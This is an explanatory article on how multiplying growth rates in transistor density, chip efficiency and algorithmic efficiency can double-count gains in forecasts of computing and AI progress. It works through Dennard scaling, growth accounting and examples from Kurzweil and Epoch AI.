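# Can gains in transistor density, chip efficiency and algorithms be multiplied? Double counting in forecasts of computing progress

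## What do the three trends measure, and why are they multiplied?

Computers have become faster and cheaper at a roughly exponential rate since the 1960s. People who forecast computing or progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often split that growth into three trends: the number of transistors on a chip; the computation a chip does per transistor, watt or dollar; and the computation a program needs to reach a given result. A common forecasting method multiplies the three growth rates. Critics say this counts some of the growth twice, which would make the product far too large. Whether it does depends largely on what each figure measures.

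### Transistors, operations and results

A transistor is an electrical switch. In the type most common in modern chips, a voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. Engineers wire a handful of these switches into a logic gate, a circuit whose output follows a fixed rule, for example "on" only when both inputs are on. A few gates can add two binary digits, and hundreds or thousands can multiply two numbers. On most chips, the switches settle into a new state at each tick of a clock signal. A designer can therefore get more arithmetic per second by using more switches, running them at a faster tick, or arranging them so that each multiplication uses fewer of them.

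Transistor count is the number of these switches on one chip. An Intel Pentium processor held nearly 5 million in 1995, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, and later chips passed a billion. Transistor density is the count divided by the chip's area, in transistors per square millimetre or, in older writing, per square inch. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that the manufacturing methods of the time could fit a quarter of a million components (transistors, resistors and the like) into a square inch. At that density, the 65,000 components he expected on a chip by 1975 would need about a quarter of a square inch. Count and density can grow at different rates because making a chip bigger also raises its count.

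The best-known of these trends is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) defines it as the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many writers use the name more loosely. *Has Moore's Law Actually Slowed Down?*, a post that argues for the narrow meaning, says the name has come to cover several separate observations. It traces the popular figure of 18 months to the Intel executive David House, who was talking about chip speed, not the number of components as Moore was. If "Moore's law" is taken to mean speed, it already includes whatever the extra transistors contributed to that speed, so the narrow meaning is safer when multiplying trends.

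Throughput is the number of operations a chip completes per second. For AI chips the usual unit is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of Google's TPU v2, an AI chip from 2017, as a grid of 128 by 128 cells. Each cell does one multiplication and one addition per clock tick, so the grid does 32,768 operations per tick. The chip has two grids and runs at about 700 million ticks per second, which gives a peak of 46 trillion FLOP/s. The peak also depends on numeric precision, the number of bits that store each number. Google's Ironwood chip of 2025 peaks at 2,307 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, so its gain over TPU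 v2 is fiftyfold or a hundredfold, depending on the Ironwood precision used.

Performance per transistor is throughput divided by transistor count, in FLOP/s per transistor. A made-up chip with 50 billion transistors and a throughput of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 20,000 operations per second per transistor. This is far below the roughly one billion times a second that a transistor can switch, because a single multiplication uses a great many transistors and many others store or move data. Performance per transistor is calculated rather than observed directly, which affects what it can be multiplied by.

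Two other ratios are often used in its place and also called chip efficiency. Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule, which equals throughput per watt, since a watt is one joule per second. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) divides the rated power of successive Nvidia chips by their throughput at 16 bits. The P100 of 2016 needed 14.14 joules per trillion operations and the B200 of 2024 needed 0.44, a 32-fold improvement. Energy per operation fell by about 31% a year on that measure, and by about 42% a year when each chip was compared at the lowest precision it supports. Price-performance is throughput per dollar of hardware. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from a chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and costs about $40,000, or 25 billion FLOP/s per dollar.

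Algorithmic efficiency is a property of the program and measures how few operations a method needs to reach a fixed result. Its natural unit is results per operation, and people usually report it as a ratio between an old method and a new one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, counted the floating-point operations that later networks needed in training to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of test images. By 2019 the best network, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet to reach that accuracy, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass. Hernandez and Brown estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 16 months.

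Counting operations rather than hours or dollars keeps faster chips out of the estimate of algorithmic progress. In one contest, entrants cut the cost of training a network to a higher accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. That factor reflects better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the hardware, so multiplying it by a hardware trend would count the chips twice.

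### The chain that invites multiplication

Put side by side, the measures fit together like fractions:

transistors × (operations per second ÷ transistors) × (results ÷ operations) = results per second

When the three measures are multiplied, transistors and operations cancel, leaving the quantity a user cares about. Suppose a training run takes 10¹⁸ operations, which the made-up chip above completes in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If the next chip has twice as many transistors and gets as much from each, and a new method needs half the operations, the same result takes a little over four minutes. The two improvements don't interfere with each other, so their combined factor is four.

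Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, applied this reasoning to the transistor count itself. The number of components on a chip, which he called complexity, had grown about 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975, and he broke this growth into factors. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32, together 640. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device advances", meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface. He saw no reason for the first two factors to slow down, but chips were already so tightly packed that better layouts could add at most another factor of four. So he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade. The two-year pace then held for decades, which suggests that it helps to break a trend into factors before extending it.

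Later forecasters applied the method to the whole chain. Hernandez and Brown compared their 44-fold algorithmic gain with an 11-fold hardware gain over the same seven years, assuming hardware efficiency had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law. The product of the two gains is 484. They called an estimate built from a similar product more speculative than the rest of the paper. To forecast AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution, the research organisation Epoch AI multiplies dollars spent by operations per dollar and by algorithmic progress, and calls the result "effective FLOP". *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) writes the last two steps as nested functions, in which money buys operations and an algorithm turns those operations into performance. That form reduces to a plain product only if a better algorithm saves the same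 proportion of operations in small runs and large ones.

### How doubling times combine

An exponential trend follows the curve Y = αe^(βt), where t is time in years, α is the starting value and β sets the pace. Its annual growth is e^β − 1, and its doubling time is T = ln 2 ÷ β. Multiplying two such curves adds their exponents, so the product grows at the pace β₁ + β₂. Since each β equals ln 2 divided by a doubling time, it follows that

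1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂

If a transistor count doubles every 24 months and algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16, then in 48 months the first doubles twice and the second three times. That makes five doublings, or one every 9.6 months. Base-2 logarithms convert growth factors into doublings, which can be added in the same way. Moore's factors of 20, 32 and 100 are about 4.3, 5 and 6.6 doublings, which add up to about 16, and 2¹⁶ is 65,536.

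The formula can also be used to work out how fast performance per transistor grows. If chip speed doubles every 18 months, as House said, and the transistor count doubles every 24, then performance per transistor doubles every 72 months, because 1/18 − 1/24 = 1/72. A forecaster who treats the 18-month figure as a separate "efficiency" trend and multiplies it by the growth in transistor count would therefore count that growth twice.

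| Trends in the forecast, with doubling times | Combined doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Count (24 months), algorithms (16 months) | 9.6 months | about 5,800-fold |
| Count (24), performance per transistor (72), algorithms (16) | 8.5 months | about 18,000-fold |
| Count (24), chip speed (18), algorithms (16) | 6.3 months | about 590,000-fold |

The last row is too high by a factor of 32, which is ten years' growth in the transistor count. The forecaster counted that growth twice, once directly and once as part of chip speed, and so expects the 18,000-fold improvement after about seven and a half years instead of ten. After two years, the same mistake inflates the forecast only by a factor of two, which could be mistaken for noise in the data.

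Published growth rates are easy to double count. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits the exponential curve above to the fastest Nvidia data-centre chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. At 16-bit precision (32-bit for the early chips, which had no 16-bit hardware), peak throughput grew by 68.7% a year, rated power by 8.6%, and throughput per watt by 55.4%. Any two of these rates determine the third, since 1.554 × 1.086 is about 1.69. Ten years of growth at the throughput rate gives a 187-fold gain per chip. Multiplying that by the ten-year gain in throughput per watt gives roughly 15,000-fold, which doesn't describe any machine because it counts the efficiency gain twice. Someone planning for a fixed number of chips needs the throughput rate, and someone with a fixed supply of electricity needs the per-watt rate.

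### One trend or several?

One argument for treating the trends as separate is that different people produce them, using different methods. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes hardware as the output of huge companies with large internal research departments, and algorithms as the output of many small artisans who watch and copy each other. A finer manufacturing process comes from physics and chemistry, while a faster way of solving an equation comes from mathematics. The trends also measure different quantities, since running a program on a newer chip doesn't change the number of operations in it. Gains from algorithms can be as large as those from hardware. *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016) compares transistor density with algorithms for the Poisson equation, which physicists use for electric and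 gravitational fields, and shows 24 doublings for each over an equivalent period, a factor of about 16 million. Chip designers also claim a separate contribution. Jouppi and colleagues say that Google's chips have "hurdled the Accelerator Wall", the thesis that Moore's law supplies most of the benefit after the first couple of generations of a specialised chip. Their evidence is a 3,600-fold rise in the peak performance of a whole TPU supercomputer over eight years, but the newer machine has 36 times as many chips, and half of each chip's hundredfold gain comes from the move to 8-bit numbers.

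The argument that the three trends are really one combines two objections, which are often confused. The first is double counting, which means including the same gain in two factors. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* attributes the growth in throughput of graphics chips, the kind that runs most AI, mainly to smaller transistors and more cores (the repeated processing units on a chip). If that is right, a forecaster who multiplies transistor growth by throughput growth has mostly counted Moore's law twice. Even Jouppi and colleagues credit denser logic for the larger multiplication grids in their newer chips. The second objection is dependence between trends: two gains may be distinct but share a cause, or one may drive the other, so forecasters cannot safely extend them separately. Moore noted in 1965 that smaller circuits can run faster for the same power per unit area, a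 link that engineers later formalised as Dennard scaling. Algorithms may depend on hardware too. *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* describes it as odd that such different kinds of work improve at similar rates, and suggests a common cause, perhaps that better machines let researchers try more ideas or use known methods that smaller machines could not run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay on large language models, the AI systems that produce text, adds that many optimisations suit only one combination of hardware and model size. Engineers have to redo that work whenever the combination changes, and each round can yield only limited gains.

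## When does multiplying growth factors count a gain twice?

A hypothetical example shows most of the ways that multiplying growth factors can go wrong. Suppose a manufacturer's old chip has 10 billion transistors, performs 100 trillion operations per second and draws 250 watts. Its successor has 40 billion transistors, performs 1,200 trillion operations per second and draws 500 watts. Transistor count has risen 4×, throughput 12× and power 2×. Dividing throughput by transistor count shows that performance per transistor has risen 3×, from 10,000 to 30,000 operations per second. Dividing throughput by power shows that energy efficiency has risen 6×, from 0.4 to 2.4 trillion operations per joule.

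### Which factors multiply

The new chip does 12 times as much work per second as the old one, so any valid product of growth factors for the chip's speed must equal 12, and two of the possible products do.

| Product | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor count × performance per transistor | 4 × 3 = 12 | none |
| Power × energy efficiency | 2 × 6 = 12 | none |
| Transistor count × throughput | 4 × 12 = 48 | counts the extra transistors twice |
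| Throughput × energy efficiency | 12 × 6 = 72 | counts the efficiency gain twice |
| Transistor count × energy efficiency | 4 × 6 = 24 | counts part of the transistor gain twice |

In the last product, energy efficiency already includes work done by the extra transistors, so multiplying by their number again overstates the gain. This double counting is the hardest to notice because neither factor is throughput and the two sound unrelated.

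Checking the units exposes all three errors. For example, multiplying transistors by operations per second gives "transistor-operations per second", which is not a useful quantity. Growth factors hide the problem because a ratio of new to old has no units, so 4× and 12× look as if they can be multiplied regardless of what they measure. It helps to write the units back in before multiplying.

Now suppose the new chip also runs a better program, which needs 5× fewer operations for the same result. None of the chip's figures includes that reduction, so the 5× multiplies with the 12× to make 60×, and a job that took an hour takes a minute.

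That figure assumes that both programs use the same share of the chip's peak throughput. If the old program kept 40% of the arithmetic circuits busy and the new one keeps only 20% busy, perhaps because it fetches its data in an irregular order, the gain is 30×, half of what was expected. The forecaster's mistake is leaving out this factor of one half, not counting a gain twice.

The 60× can also fall to 30× if a change in numeric precision was counted twice. Suppose the 12× compares the old chip at 16 bits with the new one at 8 bits, and 2× of it comes from the shorter numbers. Suppose the programmers calculated their 5× from running times, and 2× of that came from the same switch to 8 bits. Removing the switch from either the program's gain (12 × 2.5) or the chip's gain (6 × 5) leaves 30×. If the programmers had counted operations instead, they would have avoided the error, because an 8-bit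 multiplication and a 16-bit multiplication each count as one operation. If the new program also used half as large a share of the chip's peak speed, the true gain would be only 15×.

Corrections for double counting can also go too far. Hernandez and Brown measured the 44-fold algorithmic gain in operations, so dividing it by the 11-fold hardware gain of the same years to remove the effect of hardware would discard a real reduction in the operations needed.

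### Performance per transistor is a residual

The equation "throughput = transistor count × throughput per transistor" is true by definition, so it holds for every chip. It would also hold if we used the chip's weight in grams and its throughput per gram. The product 4 × 3 = 12 is therefore correct, but this is no evidence that the 3× gain in throughput per transistor had a separate cause or will happen again.

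That 3× could have arisen in many ways. A faster clock might account for 1.5× and shorter numbers for 2×, which would leave nothing for better design. The faster clock might also be a result of the smaller transistors that made room for four times as many. Or a better layout might have gained 4× while a quarter of the transistors sat idle to keep the chip cool. Each explanation implies different future gains. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that carries out one calculation on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% efficiency, it can improve by at most another factor of two, however fast it improved before.

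Economists have argued about a similar quantity for decades. In growth accounting they split the growth of a country's output into the part that comes from more labour, the part that comes from more capital (machines and buildings) and whatever is left. The usual starting point is

Q = A × F(K, L)

where Q is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. Nobody observes A. Economists take the growth of output, subtract the growth of labour and capital, each weighted by its share of national income, and assign the remainder to A. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, gives the figures for American private business from 1948 to 1996. Output grew by 3.4% a year, labour by 1.4% and capital by 3.7%. With weights of about two-thirds for labour and one-third for capital, the inputs explain about 2.2 points, and the remaining 1.2 points are productivity growth.

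The economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder a "measure of our ignorance". As Hulten explains, it includes new technology and better organisation, but also measurement errors and every input the accountant left out. In one study of the American electrical machinery industry, the residual grew by 1.99% a year from 1960 to 1980. The researchers attributed only 35% of that growth to technical innovation, compared with 42% to economies of scale and 21% to the costs of adjusting to change. The size of a residual can also depend on how carefully people measure the inputs. In 1967, Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches refined the measures of labour and capital and found that the residual almost disappeared. Edward Denison replied that part of the difference came from the years they had chosen and part from an adjustment based on electricity use, and that without these the residual was far from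 zero.

Performance per transistor is a residual of the same kind, but it rests on an even stronger assumption, that four times the transistors would by themselves have given four times the throughput. Suppose throughput rose 12× while the transistor count rose 4×. Dividing the two credits everything else with 3×. But if the old design, enlarged fourfold, would have run only three times as fast, everything else contributed 4×.

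Studies of software use the method too. Hernandez and Brown describe how Katja Grace applied it to chess and Go in a 2013 survey of algorithmic progress. She estimated how much playing strength each doubling of hardware adds, then credited software with all the improvement that Moore's law did not explain. Software's share depends heavily on the first estimate. Suppose chess programs gained 1,000 rating points while their hardware doubled ten times. Software is credited with 500 points if each doubling added 50, but only 300 if each added 70. The two shares add up to 1,000 either way because software is assigned the remainder, so the correct total does not show that the split is right.

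### Testing whether two gains multiply

Multiplying always works for one program on one chip, but things can go wrong when a forecaster takes an algorithmic gain measured on one machine and applies it to another. Let f(hardware, algorithm) be the results per second from a given pair. The two have separate factors if

f(hardware, algorithm) = H × A

where H depends only on the hardware and A only on the algorithm. A new algorithm then raises the output of every machine by the same proportion, and a new machine does the same for every algorithm. Economists have an equivalent condition for the productivity term in their equation: an improvement is "Hicks-neutral" if it raises output by the same proportion at every combination of labour and capital.

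Testing whether hardware and software gains are separate takes four measurements, with the old and new software each run on the old and new hardware. If new hardware alone gives a 10× gain and new software alone gives 5×, separate gains would combine to 50×. A combined gain of 20× or 200× would show that they interact.

| Combination | Separate gains | Gains that overlap | Gains that reinforce each other |
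|---|---|---|---|
| Old hardware, old software | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| New hardware, old software | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Old hardware, new software | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| New hardware, new software | 50 | 20 | 200 |

The software that gave 5× on the old machine gives only 2× on the new one in the 20× case, but 20× in the 200× case. Software that spreads work over many processors can give a larger gain on the new machine, as in the 200× case, because it uses hardware that would otherwise sit idle. Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, mentions DistBelief, a 2012 system that let researchers train neural networks on large clusters of computers.

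Both kinds of interaction can arise in a job with just two stages. Suppose a run takes 100 hours, 90 for arithmetic and 10 for moving data. A chip that does arithmetic ten times as fast cuts the run to 19 hours, a gain of about 5.3×. A program that needs a tenth of the arithmetic gives the same gain on the old chip. Multiplying the two gains gives 28×, but using both changes cuts the run only to 10.9 hours, a gain of 9.2×. Either change alone saves 81 of the 90 arithmetic hours, which leaves only nine for the other to reduce, and neither speeds up data movement. If the new program instead reduces data movement by a factor of ten, it saves only nine hours on the old chip, a gain of 1.1×. On the new chip it cuts the run from 19 hours to 10, so the joint gain is 10×, compared with 5.8× from multiplying the separate gains.

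For an algorithm with two necessary parts whose compute requirements add, Cunningham and colleagues write the general case as 1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂. Once the first part needs very little compute, improving it further barely reduces the total.

When gains interact, the credit each one receives depends on the order of the steps. In the 20× case, upgrading the hardware first gives 10× from hardware and then 2× from software, while upgrading the software first gives 5× from software and then 4× from hardware. Hulten describes the Malmquist index, a compromise economists use to compare countries. They ask how much each country would produce from its own labour and capital with the other's technology, and take the geometric mean of the two answers. The same averaging here gives software √(5 × 2), about 3.2×, and hardware √(10 × 4), about 6.3×, which multiply to exactly 20 before rounding. Neither is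 a gain anyone would see on a real machine, and there is no reason to expect either from the next pair of upgrades. Hulten similarly notes that if the difference in technology between countries is not neutral, the index depends on the amounts of labour and capital at which the economist compares them.

Sometimes one of the four measurements is impossible. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post about running chess programs on old computers, notes that older 32-bit processors can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, so they cannot run larger neural networks. If the new program cannot run on the old machine, the software has no separate gain to measure there. Even where a comparison is possible, it may be unfair, because code written for graphics chips loses much of its speed on an ordinary processor. Researchers can therefore compare old and new software only on tasks that suit both generations.

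Forecasts of AI often assume that the condition holds. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an AI system's capabilities depend on algorithmic efficiency and training compute only through their product, effective compute. However, they note some evidence that algorithmic progress differs between small and large training runs.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) extends the four-way test to a range of compute. It compares training compute with time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time, for two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but share a training method. If the two gains are separate and the relationship is a power law, a better algorithm shifts the line on a logarithmic plot without changing its slope.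 A single slope for both families explained about 91% of the variation within each set of results, and about 95% after a correction for how well each model's size matched its training data. This is some evidence that the gains are separate, though the lines flattened somewhat for the largest models. Both families date from 2024, so the comparison covers very little of the history of algorithms.

### Double counting and dependence between trends

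A forecaster who counts a gain twice misstates past progress. A claimed 48× improvement for the hypothetical chip is too high, and timing both chips would show this. The forecaster can correct the error by finding the repeated gain and removing it from one of the factors.

Dependence between trends is harder to detect, because every factor and the total can be correct. Suppose training compute has grown 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3× a year, so effective compute has grown 12× a year. If neither factor includes gains counted in the other, the 12× is right even if every algorithmic advance came from experiments that only bigger computers made possible. But this dependence does affect how much credit each trend deserves and what will happen if one of them changes pace.

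Hulten gives an economic example of misplaced credit. Better technology raises output, and firms invest part of the extra output in new machines, which standard growth accounting then counts as a contribution of capital. In an idealised economy that grows steadily through technology alone, with a third of income going to capital, this method would attribute a third of the growth per worker to capital, even though capital's independent contribution would be zero. For the United States from 1948 to 1966, the method attributed 34% of growth to productivity. When Hulten added the investment that productivity growth had brought about, the figure rose to 64%. Total growth was 4.15% a year in both calculations.

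Forecasts depend on which source of growth gets the credit. Several economists attributed East Asia's rapid growth mainly to more capital and labour, and some concluded that it would have to wind down, because each additional machine adds less than the one before. Hulten replies that this overlooks the investment that new technology prompted. Crediting that investment to productivity raises productivity's share of growth in Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan from about a third to nearly half.

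In computing, the clearest link of this kind is that better machines help researchers find better algorithms, as *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* suggests and Brundage argues. By the post's estimate, hardware and algorithms improve at rates "well within a factor of two" of each other, but similar rates do not indicate double counting. If hardware and algorithmic efficiency each double ten times, the combined gain is 20 doublings even if one caused the other, provided that each measure excludes the other's gains.

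Whitfill and colleagues turn the research link into an equation. In their model, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After an initial adjustment, this gives

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ measures how strongly extra compute speeds up research and β how quickly ideas become harder to find. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate, halving that rate also halves the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. In the example above, suppose compute slows from 4× a year to 2×, which is half as many doublings. A forecaster who treats the trends as independent keeps the 3× for algorithms and predicts growth of 6× a year. Under the model, algorithmic progress falls to √3, or about 1.7×, and effective compute grows by only about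 3.5× a year. After five years the first forecast is about 7,800-fold and the second about 500-fold, although both started from the same correct account of the past.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. By simple extrapolation, AI systems would complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029. Including the slowdown in both compute and algorithms moves the date to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

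The size of these delays depends on the model's assumption that compute is the only limit on algorithmic research, which rules out AI systems speeding up that research without more compute. In a version that adds researchers as a second input, algorithmic progress slows less if the research workforce keeps growing. The evidence doesn't test this assumption. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models measures how capability rises with training compute, but it doesn't measure what drives algorithmic progress. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so the historical record does little to show whether one drove the other.

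Better evidence would come from changing one input at a time. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, but note that this would be expensive. As a cheaper option, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Together with the present rate of progress, the three answers would provide a two-by-two test of how researchers and compute affect research progress.

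## Were density, speed and energy efficiency one trend?

From the 1970s until about 2005, chipmakers could raise transistor density, switching speed and energy efficiency together by making transistors smaller and lowering their voltage in proportion. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out how these gains are related in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, and engineers now call the relationship Dennard scaling. A forecaster who finds a separate growth rate for each gain in those years may be measuring one change in several ways.

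### How one shrink produces several gains

Suppose engineers divide every length in a transistor by k, including the thickness of the insulation under its gate, the terminal that turns it on and off. They also divide the supply voltage by k. The gains then follow in order:

1. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its old area, so density rises by k².
2. The voltage across the insulation and the thickness of the insulation fall together. The electric field inside the transistor therefore stays the same, and the transistor works as before.
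3. The gate stores charge, like a capacitor. Its capacitance is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulation, so it falls by k² ÷ k = k.
4. The charge needed to switch a gate is capacitance times voltage, which falls by k². The current that delivers the charge is proportional to voltage squared divided by the thickness of the insulation, so it falls only by k. Switching therefore takes 1/k of the time, and speed rises by k.
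5. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls by k × k² = k³.
6. Power is energy per switch times switches per second. Each transistor's power falls by k³ ÷ k = k², but k² times as many transistors share the area, so power per unit area stays constant.

For a typical new generation of process technology, k was about 1.4, the square root of two. According to Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, each such generation was expected to make transistors 30% shorter, halve their area, let the clock run 40% faster, and halve the power each transistor uses. If each switch does as much useful work as before, throughput per unit area rises by a factor of 2 × 1.4, or about 2.8. Energy per switch falls by the same factor, so operations per joule also rise about 2.8×.

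Those two gains are equal because throughput per area is operations per joule times watts per area, and watts per area have not changed. Multiplying the two gains gives 8×, which counts the whole improvement twice. After five generations, the real gain would be about 180-fold and the mistaken product about 33,000-fold. Multiplying density by energy efficiency is also wrong. It gives 5.7×, although a chip of the same size and power does only 2.8 times as much work.

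Transistor count and switching speed can be multiplied, because one measures how many switches there are and the other how often each can operate. But both gains depend on the same reductions in transistor size and voltage, so a forecaster cannot safely project them separately.

For a while, the cost of a transistor fell at about the same rate as its area. Flamm explains that chipmakers kept the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon nearly constant over the long run, largely by moving to bigger wafers, the discs on which they make chips. Halving a transistor's area therefore roughly halved its cost. With a new generation every three years, the usual pace until the mid-1990s, the cost fell about 21% a year. Transistors per dollar rose mostly because density rose, so multiplying those two gains would also count one gain twice.

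### House's 18 months and Koomey's law

David House's 18-month doubling of chip performance already includes gains in both transistor count and speed, according to an archived Wikipedia article, *Moore's law*. With a new chip generation every 24 months, Dennard scaling would raise count times speed by 2.8× in that time, doubling it every 16 months. House's rate is slower, at 2.5× in 24 months. Faster switching is therefore enough to explain all the growth in performance per transistor that his figure implies, leaving no separate efficiency gain to multiply by.

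Doubling a processor's transistor count did not by itself double its speed. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) uses Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that a single processor's performance rises with the square root of its transistor count. Doubling the count then raises performance by a factor of only 1.41, and a 1.4× faster clock brings the gain to about 2× per generation. Measured gains in the late 1990s were higher. In Flamm's analysis of Intel desktop processors on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of test programs, performance from 1995 to 2000 rose by 58% a year on integer programs and 64% on programs heavy in floating-point arithmetic. That is 2.5× to 2.7× every two years, close to House's figure.

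Another 18-month figure measures the number of bits on a memory chip. Flamm writes that from the mid-1970s, each new generation of memory chip arrived about three years after the last and stored four times as many bits. That is a doubling every 18 months, and people in the industry came to treat it as a revised Moore's law. Because this figure doesn't include speed, a forecaster could reasonably multiply it, unlike House's figure, by a gain in speed.

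Koomey's law, named after the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, describes growth in energy efficiency, measured in computations per kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules). In Koomey's data for machines from 1946 to 2009, efficiency doubled about every 1.57 years. Computations per machine doubled at about the same pace, as expected if new machines used roughly as much power as old ones. Multiplying these two trends would count nearly all the growth twice.

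Dennard scaling would double operations per joule every 16 months with two-year generations and every 24 months with three-year generations, so Koomey's doubling time of 19 months is about what shrinking transistors would produce. Transistors can't explain the whole trend, though, because the data begin with vacuum-tube computers. The 19-month estimate is also uncertain. Zhang objects that the study had only about 20 data points for 1980 to 2010, and reports that Koomey later lengthened the doubling time to 2.6 years. Over a decade, that change cuts the expected gain from about 83-fold to 14-fold.

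### Is Kurzweil's quadrupling sound?

Perhaps the best-known calculation that multiplies transistor count by speed is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001). He starts from Moore's doubling of transistors every 24 months. Electrons then have less distance to travel, he writes, so "the circuits also run twice as fast" and computational power quadruples.

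Multiplying density by speed does not count anything twice, but a doubling of speed doesn't follow from Kurzweil's explanation. If a transistor takes half the area, its sides are only 30% shorter, and speed rises 1.4×. For circuits to run twice as fast, the sides would have to be half as long, but then four times as many transistors would fit in the same space and the total gain would be 8×. Under Dennard scaling, the 24-month gain is 2.8× rather than 4×. The two figures differ by a factor of 1.4 after 24 months and by a factor of nearly six after ten years. Three years later, in his entry for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil wrote only that each component runs "substantially faster".

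Clock speeds rose almost as fast as he claimed in 2001, from about 5 million ticks per second in 1981 to about 2 billion in 2000, a doubling every 2.2 years. Dennard scaling over the roughly seven generations in that period would have raised them only about 11-fold, so his explanation accounts for only part of the 400-fold rise. Performance grew more slowly than his product implies. Zhang puts the gain in processor performance over the 20 years before 2005 at 1,000-fold, a doubling every two years, whereas quadrupling every two years would have given a million-fold gain. Even in the late 1990s, Intel's processors gained at most 2.7× every two years on SPEC benchmarks.

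Kurzweil also argues that independent innovations multiply each other's effect, and gives pipelining as an example. A pipelined processor splits each instruction into short stages and works on several instructions at once. Shorter stages allow a faster clock, so a forecaster who has already counted the faster clock has counted part of the gain from pipelining. A later appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), adds the fast Fourier transform as another example. This algorithm splits a signal into its component frequencies with far fewer operations than the direct method. It doesn't make a machine perform more operations per second, so it doesn't belong in a measure of calculations per second per dollar.

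Kurzweil makes none of these mistakes in his main forecast, which extends a single trend in calculations per second for $1,000 of computer. He fits a curve to machines from the twentieth century, with no separate terms for density or clock speed. The curve gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000 and reaches his estimate for a human brain, 20 million billion, around 2023. The chip that *GATE* starts from performs about 25 trillion operations per second for each $1,000 of its price, roughly 800 times less than that estimate. The comparison is rough because it sets a whole computer against a single chip and mixes kinds of calculation. But it suggests about 13 doublings in a quarter of a century, where Kurzweil expected 23. He counted each gain only once, but his forecast still went wrong because he assumed that growth would keep accelerating.

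### What changed in the mid-2000s

Dennard scaling works only while the supply voltage keeps falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To work at a lower supply voltage, it must also turn on at a lower voltage, which steeply increases the leakage. Lecture slides from Colorado State University date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2005 and give leakage and the limits to lowering voltage as reasons.

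Suppose engineers halve the area of each transistor again but keep the voltage the same. Energy per switch falls by a factor of only 1.4, because capacitance falls but voltage does not. With twice as many transistors in the same area, each switching 1.4 times as fast, power per unit area doubles. If the old chip was already as hot as its cooling allowed, only half of the new chip's transistors can run at full speed.

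| Change in one generation | Voltage falls by 1.4× | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 2× | 2× |
| Switching speed | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Operations per joule | 2.8× | 1.4× |
| Power per area, all transistors at full speed | unchanged | 2× |
| Share of transistors that can run at full speed | all | half |
| Throughput per area at the old power limit | 2.8× | 1.4× |

Transistor count times speed is still 2.8× in the right-hand column, but the chip delivers only half of that. The product is too high because it leaves out the share of transistors in use, not because the forecaster counted anything twice. That share didn't matter as long as chipmakers could run all the transistors.

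In practice, designers stopped making clocks faster. Flamm dates the stall in clock speeds to 2003 and 2004, when running processors reliably at higher speeds began to require disproportionately more power. For more than a decade afterwards, Intel sold no processor faster than 4 billion ticks per second. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. The extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores speed it up by 4.7× and sixteen by 6.4×, and no number of cores can reach 10×. This limit is known as Amdahl's law.

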